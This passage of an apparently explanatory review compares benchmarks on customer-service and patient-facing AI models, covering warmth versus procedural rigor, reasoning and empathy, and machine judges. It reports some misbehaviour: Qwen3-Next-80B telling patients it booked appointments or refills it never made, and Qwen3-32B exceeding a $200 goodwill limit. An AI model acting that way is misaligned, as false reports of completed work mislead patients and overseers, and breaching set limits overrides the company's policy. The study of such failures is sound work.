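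| GPT-4o mini | 62.6% | 17.0% | 8.4% | 12.0% | 20.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 92.0% | 4.8% | 1.2% | 2.0% | 18.7% |

Qwen3-32B made an offer in its first reply in 92% of conversations, when the customer had revealed less than a fifth of the facts. Ng and colleagues call this premature goodwill commitment and argue that the models use money as a shortcut to closing the complaint. The amounts were more sensible than the timing, since most models offered more for more serious complaints. GPT-5 averaged about $42 for the mildest group and $60 for the most serious.

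In one conversation, a customer had paid $399 for an airline lounge membership that turned out not to cover her flight. Qwen3-32B offered her $50 in its first reply, then $200, then $300, which broke the $200 limit. It went back to $200 and only then explained which lounges the membership covered. The extra money didn't make the conversation any warmer, and she left to dispute the charge.

Asking more questions doesn't necessarily help either. When a customer complained that a hotel booking had vanished from the website, GPT-5 immediately offered him $30. It then kept asking for details, such as the price before tax, even after he said he had already given the main ones. He mostly wanted to know what had gone wrong.

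Ng and colleagues also tested the assistants with the customer's full account provided at the start. All three justice scores rose, and the assistants showed more empathy and offered moderately more goodwill. When the facts came out gradually, conversations often stayed polite, but the assistants learned little.

Some of the apparent coldness may therefore come from a lack of information. An assistant can't acknowledge that a customer was too tired to enjoy the main hike of her trip if the hike never comes up. Asking the right questions is part of a good process and makes empathy possible, which is one reason the two might improve together.

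### Written procedures raised both scores

Ng and colleagues worked with hospitality and service professionals to develop standard operating procedures for handling complaints, then gave the procedures to four models. Both scores rose for every model. If following a procedure made assistants colder, their interactional scores should have fallen.

| Model | Interactional, without SOP | Interactional, with SOP | Procedural, without SOP | Procedural, with SOP |
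|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.17 | 3.86 | 3.35 | 3.83 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 3.47 | 3.88 | 3.13 | 3.70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.20 | 2.71 | 2.30 | 2.65 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.92 | 3.35 | 2.83 | 3.27 |

GPT-5 gained more on personal treatment than on process. This was probably not due to chance, since its average interactional score had a standard deviation of only 0.03 across five repeated runs of 100 scenarios. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro also did not improve by making larger offers, since the average goodwill they offered fell slightly.

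This result is stronger evidence against a trade-off than a correlation across models, because it compares each model with itself. However, complaint procedures commonly include instructions to acknowledge the customer's distress, so the models may have learned how to be warm from the SOPs. The scores also measure how fair the process looked to a judge, not whether the assistants followed each step of the SOP. A stricter test would use a procedure that doesn't mention tone and check the assistant's actions against it.

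Examples of how staff had handled earlier complaints produced smaller gains than the SOPs, and combining the two removed most of the improvement. GPT-5's interactional score fell back to 3.28 and its procedural score to 3.44. Ng and colleagues suspect that the models struggled to reconcile specific examples with general instructions. The longer prompt hurt both qualities, which would be unexpected if improving one came at the expense of the other.

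Extra reasoning had mixed effects. GPT-5 improved fairly consistently when prompted to reason step by step or to plan before acting, but the gains depended on the model. Self-refinement, in which a model criticizes and rewrites its own draft, consistently lowered the justice scores. The rewriting often made a reasonable reply worse by stalling the conversation or drifting from what the customer wanted.

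### Training a small model on good complaint handling

Ng and colleagues also trained Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to handle complaints better. They began with supervised fine-tuning on 5,125 replies from high-scoring conversations, then used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies to make the better one more likely. The table compares the results with GPT-5's on complaints kept out of the training data.

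| Model | Interactional | Procedural | Distributive | Average goodwill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 2.85 | 2.76 | 3.23 | $86.25 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT | 3.39 | 3.34 | 3.68 | $51.05 |
| Qwen3-8B after SFT and DPO | 3.69 | 3.46 | 3.60 | $44.59 |
| GPT-5 | 3.11 | 3.37 | 3.84 | $57.95 |

After training, the small model overtook GPT-5 on personal treatment and process, while offering about half as much goodwill as before. GPT-5 still reached fairer outcomes, and the DPO stage slightly lowered the small model's distributive score.

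Training can therefore improve rigor and warmth together if the examples contain both. The experiment doesn't test whether training for warmth alone would damage rigor. Ng and colleagues also used justice scores to help choose the training conversations, so the model may partly have learned what the judge rewards.

### Do procedure and communication rank models alike?

The support benchmark by Laskar and colleagues is a better test of procedural rigor because the assistants have to call tools. The team at Dialpad, a business communications company, extracted 858 recurring workflows from about 350,000 real transcripts, kept 80 after automated and expert checks, and wrote scenarios for them with simulated customers. One workflow requires the assistant to verify a caller's name before revealing an appointment. The final 500 scenarios include only those GPT-5.5 had completed, so the set may leave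 out some of the hardest cases.

Five machine judges scored workflow adherence and communication quality from 1 to 5. These are the average scores for eight of the 17 models, with each model's rank in parentheses:

| Model | Workflow adherence | Communication quality | Passed the automatic check |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3.51 (1) | 4.23 (1) | 90.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.16 (4) | 4.06 (3) | 78.6% |
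| GPT-5 | 2.86 (6) | 3.39 (8) | 78.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.66 (7) | 2.86 (10) | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-14B | 2.45 (10) | 3.42 (7) | 78.6% |
| Ministral-8B | 2.17 (13) | 2.34 (15) | 86.8% |
| GPT-5 nano | 2.08 (14) | 2.76 (11) | 79.8% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.38 (17) | 1.56 (17) | 68.0% |

The two rankings largely agree. Their rank correlation is 0.93, and no model's position differs by more than three places. Some models still have uneven profiles. For example, Qwen3.5-9B follows workflows better than Qwen3-14B but communicates worse.

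The judges' instructions define good communication as concise, natural and free of repetition, with one question at a time, so a brisk, cold assistant could get full marks.

The automatic check measures procedure without relying on a judge's general impression. A program checks whether the assistant called the required tools, recovered from any attempt to use a tool it didn't have, and ended the conversation. The rank correlation between the pass rate on this check and communication quality is only 0.30, in large part because the three Ministral models usually passed the check but communicated worse than almost every other model. Without them, the correlation is 0.68.

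The automatic check is crude. Ministral-8B passed it in 86.8% of conversations, but on average the judges counted only 10.8% as successful, because they also considered whether the assistant solved the problem and followed the policy. The true link between procedure and communication is probably weaker than 0.93, but neither measure shows a conflict between the two.

### Fluent conversations that break the procedure

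An assistant can sound sensible in every message and still take the customer through the wrong process. Burdisso, Villatoro-Tello and colleagues (2026), in *DIALFORK*, call this procedural hallucination. Hallucination usually means stating something false, but here every sentence can be true while the conversation as a whole goes wrong. They describe four types:

- **Wrong procedure:** The assistant searches for apartments when the user only wants to book a viewing.
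- **Wrong step:** It skips, repeats or reorders steps, for instance by announcing a booking before asking which apartment the user wants to see.
- **Wrong goal:** It collects feedback when it should be making the booking.
- **Conflicting instruction:** It keeps the right goal but follows another rule that gets in the way, such as confirming every detail.

A clumsy instruction about warmth could make an assistant keep delaying the next step, for example by requiring it to reassure the customer in every message.

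To study these errors, Burdisso and colleagues simulated correct conversations, then replayed each one and inserted a bad instruction at a chosen turn. This gave them 36,278 conversations, including the correct originals, and they knew where each altered one went wrong. Annotators who didn't know how the conversations had been made gave the correct ones an average of 94 out of 100 for following the procedure, compared with 14 for conversations that had the wrong procedure, step or goal from the start.

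Language models found the errors harder to locate unless they had the procedure. Five open models read complete conversations and tried to identify the first wrong turn:

| | Without the procedure | With the procedure |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty conversations flagged | 72–83% | 93–97% |
| Average distance from the first wrong turn | 4.5–6.5 turns | 1.8–2.6 turns |
| Correct conversations wrongly flagged | 10–30% | 17–82% |

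A company that reviews transcripts without the SOP is therefore likely to miss many procedural errors. The experiment doesn't show how often assistants make such errors in practice, because Burdisso and colleagues caused them deliberately.

### When sympathy counts as a fault

In health care, a sympathetic opening can delay information that the patient needs urgently. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested 10 models as assistants for primary care patients. Each model handled the same 1,200 cases and could book appointments, request refills and message a doctor through simulated tools.

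Two machine judges scored six aspects of each conversation. Of these, workflow accuracy is the closest to procedural rigor. Warmth falls under both clinical helpfulness and conversational quality. Clinical helpfulness includes empathy, health education and help the patient didn't think to ask for. Conversational quality covers brevity, clarity and a neutral tone. The table gives the average scores for six of the models, some of which already have successors.

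| Model | Workflow accuracy | Clinical helpfulness | Conversational quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4.41 | 4.23 | 4.40 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4.32 | 4.19 | 4.69 |
| GPT-5.4 | 4.44 | 4.04 | 4.56 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.72 | 3.82 | 4.49 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 4.02 | 3.63 | 3.65 |
| Qwen3-Next-80B | 2.98 | 3.57 | 3.16 |

Vatanparvar and colleagues see a trade-off between helpfulness and natural conversation, since an assistant that provides more clinical content may sound less natural. Their example is Gemini 3 Flash, which ranked third for conversation but was only moderately helpful. Claude Opus 4.8, by contrast, was the most helpful but had the lowest conversation score of the four strongest models.

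Across all 10 models, however, conversational quality tends to rise with both helpfulness (rank correlation 0.83) and workflow accuracy (0.73), so the trade-off describes a few models better than it describes the group. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash are clear exceptions, one stronger on workflow and the other on conversation.

The rubric rewards empathy under helpfulness but penalizes "presumptuous empathy" under conversational quality. Sympathetic preambles count as a fault when the assistant adds them regardless of context or when they delay the information the patient needs. For example, someone with chest pain should read the advice to call an ambulance before any reassurance. Vatanparvar and colleagues add that this language can feel patronizing in sensitive conversations, such as those about mental health.

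Qwen3-Next-80B had the most trouble with conversational quality. It failed nearly a third of its conversations on this measure, largely because stock phrases like "You've got this" buried the medical advice. The problem was worst with anxious patients. The model also often told patients that it had booked an appointment or submitted a refill when it hadn't called any tool. Its emotional style may not have caused these false claims, since it was the weakest model overall.

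Asking questions can show interest in the patient and also be part of the procedure. When a patient asks for a refill, the assistant should first check for new symptoms or drug interactions, but the models often processed the request without asking. This was a major reason for low triage scores, which measure whether the assistant gathered enough information to judge how urgently the patient needed care. Triage pass rates ranged from 32% to 88%.

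### When the policy has no single right answer

Procedural rigor is harder to define when the company's rules are unclear. Amazon's return policy, for example, requires items to be in unused condition but doesn't define "unused." If a customer had worn a pair of boots once around the house, a shop with that policy could defend either accepting or refusing the return.

*DRIP-R* (Borkakoty, Pohl and colleagues, 2026) contains 40 return requests built around such gaps, each paired with 10 simulated customers. GPT-5, GPT-4.1, gpt-oss-120b and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B all agreed on the outcome in only 4.2% of the 400 scenarios. In 13.3%, each model reached a different outcome, such as a full refund, a partial refund, a denial and a transfer to a human.

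Models also gave inconsistent results when the same scenarios were repeated. Any two runs of GPT-4.1 reached the same outcome 69.5% of the time, and any two runs of gpt-oss-120b only 28.6%. Three annotators listed the plausible outcomes for 10 of the requests, and their lists differed for nine of them. In cases this ambiguous, a benchmark has no single correct action to check for, so it can only assess rigor by whether the policy supports the assistant's decision.

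Unclear rules also let the assistant's manner influence the decision more. Borkakoty and colleagues gave the assistants personalities ranging from direct to very helpful. In all four models, the direct version denied the most requests and the very helpful version denied the fewest.

The researchers' description of the very helpful personality allowed it to bend small rules and make exceptions, so they changed leniency along with warmth. The result is therefore not clear evidence that warmth undermines rigor. An approval also wasn't necessarily a breach, since the policy often supported more than one outcome. A fairer test would compare their agreeable personality, which acknowledges the customer's feelings but stays within the policy, with a colder version that has the same limits.

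Clarifying the policy helped more reliably. Borkakoty and colleagues added text that resolved the ambiguities in a test on 80 scenarios, and the average score rose on every dimension they measured, including dialogue quality. A fixed rule that dictated the resolution worked less well because it sometimes contradicted the model's own reasoning. The SOPs in ServiceBench likewise improved both the decision and the conversation.

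### What simulated customers can show

Simulated customers let researchers repeat a case while changing one part of it. Borkakoty and colleagues paired every request with every customer, so they could compare how different customers fared with the same problem, which *SAGE* could not do. More extraverted and more neurotic customers got more favorable results relative to the company's interests, and more agreeable customers got less favorable ones, but the effects were tiny, with no correlation larger than 0.11.

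Experienced raters found the simulations fairly realistic. People with at least two years in the service industry gave the customers in ServiceBench an average of 4.12 out of 5. Clinicians gave the conversations in the patient benchmark 4.78 but noticed that some simulated patients used clinical jargon. Vatanparvar and colleagues point out that a real patient's mood can change after bad news, while each simulated patient keeps the same personality throughout.

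Realistic conversations don't guarantee stable scores. Ng and colleagues replaced GPT-5 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the customer and tested the assistants again. They describe the assistants' behavior as broadly consistent, but some interactional scores changed a lot:

| Assistant | GPT-5 as customer | DeepSeek-V4-Pro as customer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 3.28 | 3.25 |
| Qwen3-32B | 2.92 | 2.72 |
| GPT-4o | 2.72 | 2.87 |
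| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.52 | 3.22 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash gained 0.70 points, about as much as GPT-5 gained from a written SOP, and moved from last of these four to nearly tied for first. A ranking of assistants by warmth may therefore depend on which model plays the customer. Comparing one assistant with and without an SOP is more reliable because the simulated customer stays the same, but those comparisons also need to be repeated with other simulators.

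Simulation is weakest as evidence of how customers would feel. The simulated customers accepted GPT-5's handling in 96% of complaints, but they were prompted to end the conversation once the response seemed fair and reasonable. Ng and colleagues didn't test human service agents on the same complaints, so the 96% has no human baseline. Real customers may also accept a voucher because they are tired of arguing, and never book with the company again.

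## Whether reasoning models are less empathetic than chat models

When researchers switch a model's reasoning on and off, its replies stay about equally empathetic, but whether training a model for logic makes it colder is still largely untested. Such an effect is a common explanation for uneven profiles. It is plausible in principle because developers often train reasoning models with rewards for correct answers in math and code, not for kindness. DeepSeek-R1 seems to fit this explanation, since its chat score in *SAGE* was lower than its logic score and reply length would predict.

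### Reasoning while answering and training to reason

A reasoning model could be cold for two reasons. Working through a problem before replying might push it toward analysis and away from sympathy. Or the training that taught it to reason might have made all its replies colder, even when it doesn't reason first.

Much of the evidence that reasoning models are colder than chat models comes from comparing different models, such as o3 and GPT-5.4, that also differ in age, size, training data and intended tone.

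Some models let the user turn reasoning on or off. The weights, the prompt and the customer's message stay the same, so a consistent difference in empathy between the two settings must come from reasoning at the time of answering.

This within-model comparison can't measure the effect of reasoning training, because the same trained weights produce both replies. Suppose a model would have scored 8 out of 10 for empathy before its reasoning training, and scores 6 afterward whether or not it reasons before replying. Switching reasoning on and off would show no effect, even though the training lowered the score by 2 points.

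| Comparison | What stays the same | What it isolates |
|---|---|---|
| Two different models | The test | Neither effect |
| One model with reasoning on and off | Weights and prompt | Reasoning while answering |
| One model before and after reasoning training, with reasoning off both times | Starting weights and prompt | The training |

### A claim that its authors withdrew

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior — and Would Our Instruments Tell Us?*, tested 49 models on emotional support. A language model played someone who was grieving, lonely or otherwise struggling, and talked to the assistant for three turns. Claude Sonnet 4.6 then graded each conversation on nine dimensions, including advice restraint, which means holding back suggestions when the user wants to be heard.

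Three reasoning models, o1, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, scored below the newer GPT-5.4 and Claude 4.5 models on eight of the nine dimensions. The exception was safety, where both groups were already near the maximum. Comparisons on matched scenarios also showed large gaps in advice restraint, which has a 10-point scale:

| Reasoning model | Comparison model | Difference in advice restraint |
|---|---|---|
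| o3 | GPT-5.4 | −2.21 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek-V3.2 | −1.92 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | GLM-4-9B | −2.74 |

An earlier version of the paper concluded that tuning a model for reasoning "actively degrades warm restraint." But o3 and DeepSeek-R1 date from early 2025, and the models that outscored them were considerably newer. Huang and colleagues compared o1 with GPT-4 Turbo, a chat model closer to it in age but still older, and o1 scored higher on all nine dimensions, by an average of 0.85 points. Newer models scored higher in both comparisons, so progress between generations could explain the results without any effect of reasoning. Calling GPT-5.4 a chat model is also questionable, because it can reason before it answers.

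The researchers switched reasoning on and off in 11 models to separate its effect from other differences between models. Each model handled the same scenarios, usually 24 to 27, in both settings. A negative change in the table means the model showed less restraint with reasoning on.

| Model | Change in advice restraint | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | +1.51 | +0.77 to +2.26 |
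| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +1.15 | +0.67 to +1.65 |
| GLM-4.5-Air | +0.39 | −0.47 to +1.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | +0.33 | +0.08 to +0.64 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | +0.21 | −0.19 to +0.62 |
| Kimi K2.5 | −0.13 | −0.56 to +0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | −0.19 | −0.58 to +0.18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −0.24 | −0.54 to +0.03 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | −0.25 | −0.56 to +0.05 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | −0.38 | −0.82 to +0.08 |
| Qwen3-32B | −0.55 | −1.41 to +0.33 |

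No model got significantly worse, and three improved. The average change was +0.17, with a confidence interval from −0.17 to +0.57, so Huang and colleagues withdrew their claim. The average is positive because of large gains by Qwen3.5-27B and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Without those two models, it is −0.09, with an interval from −0.28 to +0.12.

Reasoning may still lower empathy scores slightly in some models, but not by enough to explain the gaps between models. DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 0.38 points lower when it reasoned, while DeepSeek-R1 scored 1.92 points below DeepSeek-V3.2. Reasoning lowered GPT-5.4's score by 0.19 points, and o3 scored 2.21 points below GPT-5.4.

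Huang and colleagues now describe the original effect as an artifact of comparing distinct models. They are right about reasoning at the time of answering, but their test doesn't show whether reasoning training contributed to the gaps. The GLM pair gives the most reason to think it did, because the two models come from the same developer and are the same size, yet have the largest gap of the three pairs. They may still differ in other parts of their training.

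The test also covers only advice restraint, and one model graded every conversation. Any bias the judge has toward models from its own family should matter less than usual, since each model is compared only with itself. The gain for Qwen3.5-27B should be treated with some caution, because a separate check found that this model sometimes leaked its private reasoning into its replies, which may have affected the comparison.

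Holding back advice is also an odd measure of warmth for customer service. The customer with the late boots wants to know what will happen to her $80, and an assistant that only listened would fail her. A test for service assistants would need to score how well the assistant acknowledges her situation while it deals with the refund.

### Better at reading the user, about as empathetic

*Enjoy Your Talk* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how well a model understands a user and how empathetically it replies. In each turn, the model first labeled the simulated user's stated intent, hidden intent and emotion, then wrote its reply from a separate prompt. Gemini 3.1 Pro graded the replies for empathy and two other qualities.

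The benchmark includes 17 models, counting versions with reasoning on and off separately. Only two models from Google's Gemma 4 family appear in both versions. Each had 100 conversations with users built from structured demographic profiles and 100 with users built from paragraphs of free text.

| Model and user profiles | Hidden intent, off → on | Emotion, off → on | Empathy score, off → on |
|---|---|---|---|
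| Gemma 4 31B, structured | 33.5% → 41.9% | 33.7% → 33.2% | 72.3 → 72.2 |
| Gemma 4 31B, free text | 30.4% → 77.0% | 13.8% → 71.6% | 69.5 → 68.7 |
| Gemma 4 26B, structured | 28.2% → 48.5% | 29.9% → 39.3% | 73.5 → 71.5 |
| Gemma 4 26B, free text | 27.8% → 77.5% | 14.1% → 72.8% | 66.7 → 70.5 |

With free-text profiles, reasoning raised the accuracy of the emotion labels about fivefold, but the empathy of the replies changed by no more than 4 points out of 100. Gong and colleagues note that reasoning slightly hurt empathy in the smaller model. Its score did fall by 2.0 with structured profiles, but it rose by 3.8 with free text, so the results don't show a consistent loss.

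The large improvement in labeling may partly reflect a problem with the test. Without reasoning, both models labeled emotions much less accurately with free-text profiles than with structured ones, so the longer free-text profiles may have disrupted the labeling itself.

Other studies found smaller effects on understanding. In *PerSo* (2026), a test of social understanding in persuasive conversations, reasoning raised Qwen3.5-397B's accuracy on emotions from 41.0% to 48.75%. But it lowered the 35B version's accuracy on intent from 73.75% to 66.5%, the opposite of the Gemma result. The researchers suggest that reasoning helps with subtle cues but adds needless complexity when the answer is plain in the text.

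*Task Complexity Matters* (2026) supports that idea. In its comparisons, models scored 2.0 points higher with reasoning than without it at recognizing fine-grained emotions, but 4.8 points lower at judging whether movie reviews were positive and 3.6 points lower for product reviews.

A service assistant could therefore benefit from reasoning when a customer's mood affects the procedure, as it does in *SAGE*'s telecom scenario. But recognizing the mood doesn't guarantee a kind reply, since an assistant can correctly label a customer as distressed and then write only "The return period ended on Tuesday."

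### Emotional support and general ability

*HEART* (2026) suggests that the most capable models are relatively good at emotional support, which is the opposite of what we would expect if models became less empathetic as they got better at logic. The researchers took 300 unfinished support conversations, mostly from an existing collection, and had people and language models write the next reply. Human raters and machine judges then compared the replies in pairs, with the writers' identities hidden.

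*HEART* turns such comparisons into ratings like those used in chess. Across 15 models, the ratings correlate at 0.70 with an index of general ability that combines tests of knowledge, reasoning, math and coding. The index therefore accounts for about half of the variation in the ratings (0.70² = 0.49).

Three Llama models near the bottom on both measures contribute a lot to that correlation. Without them, it falls to 0.41, which still gives no sign of a conflict between general ability and empathy but leaves much more of the variation unexplained.

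| Model | General ability index | Emotional-support rating |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 66 | 1611.8 |
| o3 | 65 | 1587.5 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 42 | 1539.1 |
| GPT-4o | 36 | 1495.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 60 | 1477.7 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 65 | 1471.0 |

o3 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview have the same score for general ability, but their emotional-support ratings differ by 116.5 points. Under the rating formula, o3 should win about 66% of direct comparisons:

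**1 / (1 + 10^(−116.5/400)) ≈ 0.66**

Both are reasoning models, so reasoning can't explain the gap. o3 also outscored the chat models GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 mini, although it had seemed cold compared with GPT-5.4 in the tests by Huang and colleagues. Whether o3 seems empathetic depends heavily on which model it is compared with.

A model's developer may matter more than whether it is a reasoning model. A straight line fitted to the 15 models rises by about 3.3 rating points for each point on the ability index. All four OpenAI models are above the line, and all three Gemini models are well below it. OpenAI's two reasoning models average 37 points above the line and its two chat models average 42. That 5-point difference is small compared with the gap between the OpenAI and Gemini models.

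These leanings don't hold in every test. The Gemini models in *SAGE* had higher chat scores than their logic scores predicted. GPT-5.5 had the lowest empathy score of any model in the benchmark by Gong and colleagues, who say this is because its replies were often refusals or focused on carrying out tasks. Good results in *HEART* don't guarantee that a developer's models will be warm in a company's own service.

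*HEART* also used a prompt instructing models to acknowledge the person's feelings and reply in one to three sentences, so the ratings are weak evidence of the tone a model would use by default. The researchers disabled chain-of-thought, or written intermediate reasoning, but it's unclear what this meant for o3, which normally reasons before every reply. Several of the researchers work for Hippocratic AI, a health care company whose model, Polaris 4.0, ranked second but isn't among the 15 models in the correlation.

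Reasoning can also change how warm an assistant seems without changing the reply. In *Watching AI Think* (2026), displaying a chatbot's "thinking" affected how empathetic, warm and competent people found it. Delay may also affect how warm an assistant seems, especially on the phone. *HEART* reports a median wait of about 13.8 seconds before o3 begins to answer, which is long enough for a caller to wonder whether anyone is there. A within-model test that grades only the final text would miss both effects.

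### What training might explain

Huang and colleagues found that advice restraint fell by 2.44 points from GPT-4.1 to GPT-5. GPT-5 reasons before it answers and GPT-4.1 doesn't, so the drop looks at first like strong support for the idea that logic makes models cold. The average over all nine dimensions fell by only 0.32, so an overall score would have hidden most of the change. GPT-5 usually opened with a kind sentence and then gave a bulleted list of suggestions, even to users who had said they didn't want any.

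Adding an instruction to reflect and validate the user's feelings, and to give advice only if asked, raised GPT-5's score from 5.91 to 9.32, above GPT-4.1's usual score of 8.27. Two judges from other developers also scored GPT-5 higher with the instruction, but by smaller margins of 1.67 and 1.50 points.

GPT-5 could evidently hold back, but didn't by default. This may also explain why it ranked first in *HEART*, where the three-sentence limit left little room for a list of suggestions. Huang and colleagues hypothesize that OpenAI pushed the model too hard toward helpfulness in training. GPT-5.4 later regained 1.71 points, so a model can reason and still show more restraint than GPT-5 did.

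Later generations often improved in other families too. Among Qwen models, emotional-support scores correlated more strongly with generation (rank correlation 0.80) than with size (0.57). But a new generation can change the data, training methods and intended tone all at once, so these results don't show what caused the improvement.

Researchers can narrow down which stage of training changes a model's behavior by testing saved copies of the model after each stage. *When Empathy Misses the Goal* (2026) did this with OLMo 2 7B, an open model, and measured how often its advice served a different goal from the user's. In cases that combined distress with a practical constraint, this happened 52.3% of the time both before and after supervised fine-tuning (SFT). It fell to 13.8% after direct preference optimization (DPO), the training on better and worse replies that Ng and colleagues also used.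 Both stages are ordinary chat training, and the results don't include a reasoning stage.

The next version, Olmo 3, does have a reasoning model. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) describes its training as SFT, DPO and then reinforcement learning (RL) with rewards for answers that a program can verify. The developers built the chat model from an early copy of the reasoning model, so comparing the two finished models wouldn't isolate the effect of reasoning training, even though the Olmo family is well documented.

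*Mind the (DH) Gap!* (2026) tested the Olmo 3 copies on choices between risky options. The reasoning and chat versions already differed after SFT, and neither DPO nor RL changed the results systematically. These results aren't direct evidence about empathy, but they show that a difference between reasoning and chat models needn't come from RL.

Researchers have tried the reverse experiment, training models for empathy and then testing their reasoning. In *Evolving Support Priorities in Empathetic Reinforcement Learning* (2026), four Qwen models gained an average of 5.83 points on a coding test and stayed about the same in math. Their ability to follow precise instructions, which is closer to procedural rigor, improved slightly in two models and declined slightly in the other two. Empathy training therefore didn't cause a general loss of reasoning ability, but the experiment doesn't show how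 reasoning training affects empathy.

As of December 2026, there seems to be no published study of a model's empathy before and after reasoning-focused RL. Olmo 3 would make one fairly easy, because researchers could give the same complaints and service prompt to the copies from just before and just after the RL stage. They could also suppress the written reasoning in both copies by inserting an empty block where it would normally go, as the study of output diversity did. If empathy still dropped with the reasoning suppressed, that would suggest that the training caused it.

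## How well machine judges measure warmth

Nearly every empathy or chat score in the comparisons so far came from a machine judge. These judges almost always distinguish a caring reply from a curt one. But when two replies differ only slightly in empathy, the judges' choices match people's only a little more often than chance.

### How a judge scores empathy

A judge's prompt contains the customer's message, the assistant's reply and a rubric that describes each score. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* (Shi, Mehreen and colleagues, 2026) used GPT-4o to grade counseling replies from 1 to 5. The table summarizes the paper's rubric and adds an invented opening for the boots case at each score.

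| Score | Rubric in brief | Possible opening |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ignores the emotion, or is blunt or detached | "The return period ended on Tuesday." |
| 2 | Minimal, generic sympathy | "We're sorry for any inconvenience." |
| 3 | Clear acknowledgment, but fairly generic | "I'm sorry to hear about your father." |
| 4 | Warm and responsive to the emotional need | "I'm sorry about your father, and I can see how the return slipped." |
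| 5 | Highly compassionate and emotionally precise | "I'm sorry about your father. After days at the hospital, nobody would be thinking about a return deadline." |

The judge returns a whole number and a brief reason. Its prompt includes an instruction not to confuse empathy with correctness, so the warm refusal and the warm refund should get the same score.

A completed refund is easier to grade than warmth because a program can check the shop's records to see whether $80 went back to the customer. Warmth has no comparable right answer, since one customer might find the last reply in the table kind and another might find it too familiar for a shoe shop. A rubric narrows these differences, but the grader still has to decide what counts as generic.

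### Agreement and chance

The simplest way to check a judge is to have people grade the same replies and count how often the grades match. This percentage can mislead, because two graders who mostly say yes will often agree by luck. Suppose a person and a judge each call 80% of replies empathetic, choosing independently at random. Both would say yes to 64% of the replies and no to 4%, so they would agree on 68%.

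Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

**κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)**

It is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at the level of chance, and negative for anything worse.

On a five-point scale, ordinary kappa treats a near miss as harshly as a wild one. Quadratic weighted kappa squares the difference between the two scores, so large misses count much more:

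**Weighted κ = 1 − (average squared difference / average squared difference expected by chance)**

Here a person and two judges grade four replies:

| Reply | Person | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 4 | 5 | 4 | 2 |

Each judge matches the person on two replies out of four, and ordinary kappa is 0.33 for both. Weighted kappa compares the average squared difference between the judge's and the person's scores with the average expected by chance. To get the chance figure, we pair each of the person's scores with each of the judge's and average the 16 squared differences, which gives 3.5 for either judge. Judge A's actual average is 0.5, so its weighted kappa is 1 − 0.5/3.5, or 0.86. Judge B's actual average is 4.5, so its weighted kappa is −0.29.

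Weighted kappa also penalizes a judge for being consistently generous. If a person scores four replies 1, 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores them 2, 3, 4 and 5, kappa is 0.71, even though the judge ranks the replies in the right order. Consistent generosity does little harm when comparing models.

### How closely judges match people

*Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested an assistant at the British bank NatWest that questions customers about suspicious payments and sorts their cases into fraud, scams and disputes. The bank's experts and GPT-4.1 both graded conversations on ten yes-or-no criteria.

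In *Decoupled Dual-Stage Generation to Balance Factuality and Empathy in Customer-Support Dialogue Systems*, Kim, Choi and Huang (2026) had two people and GPT-4o-mini grade 400 replies to visitors at a Korean research institute. The graders scored reflection (how deeply a reply engages with the user's emotions) and alignment (how well it fits the type and strength of those emotions).

For comparison, the Oxford preprint *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2025) checks a judge that only had to mark answers right or wrong. The judge, GPT-4o, had the correct answer in its prompt, and two of the researchers marked the same 235 replies.

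| Quality graded | Judge with people | People with each other |
|---|---|---|
| Factual correctness (Oxford) | 86.0% and 90.2% (κ 0.73 and 0.81) | 95.7% (κ 0.92) |
| Objective criteria, such as compliance (NatWest) | 76–92% | – |
| Empathy and frustration (NatWest) | About 60% | – |
| Reflection (Korea) | Weighted κ 0.56 | Weighted κ 0.57 |
| Alignment (Korea) | Weighted κ 0.64 | Weighted κ 0.44 |

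Atreya and colleagues give the lowest agreement between the judge and the experts on objective criteria as 79% in one passage and 76% in another. Both figures are well above the 60% agreement on empathy, which is poor for a yes-or-no question. If the judge and the experts each said yes half the time, 60% agreement would mean a kappa (agreement corrected for chance) of 0.2. If each said yes 80% of the time, kappa would be −0.25.

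Chance could also inflate agreement on the objective criteria. Two graders who each found 90% of conversations compliant would agree 82% of the time by chance alone, so the raw percentages don't show how large the gap in agreement between objective and emotional criteria is. Atreya and colleagues suggest that people may need to check emotionally sensitive cases.

In the Korean study, Kim and colleagues compared the judge, GPT-4o-mini, with the average of two people's scores. On alignment, the judge agreed with that average better than the two people agreed with each other. This doesn't make it a better grader than a person, because averaging smooths out individual quirks. If weighted kappa behaves roughly like a correlation, the judge's agreement with one person would be about 0.50 on reflection and 0.54 on alignment. That would make it about as good as a second human grader, a little worse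 on reflection and a little better on alignment.

The Oxford figures show why empathy is harder to judge than correctness. Two people almost always agreed on whether an answer was correct, so a judge that disagreed with both was probably wrong. But when two people agree only moderately about empathy, no judge can match both closely.

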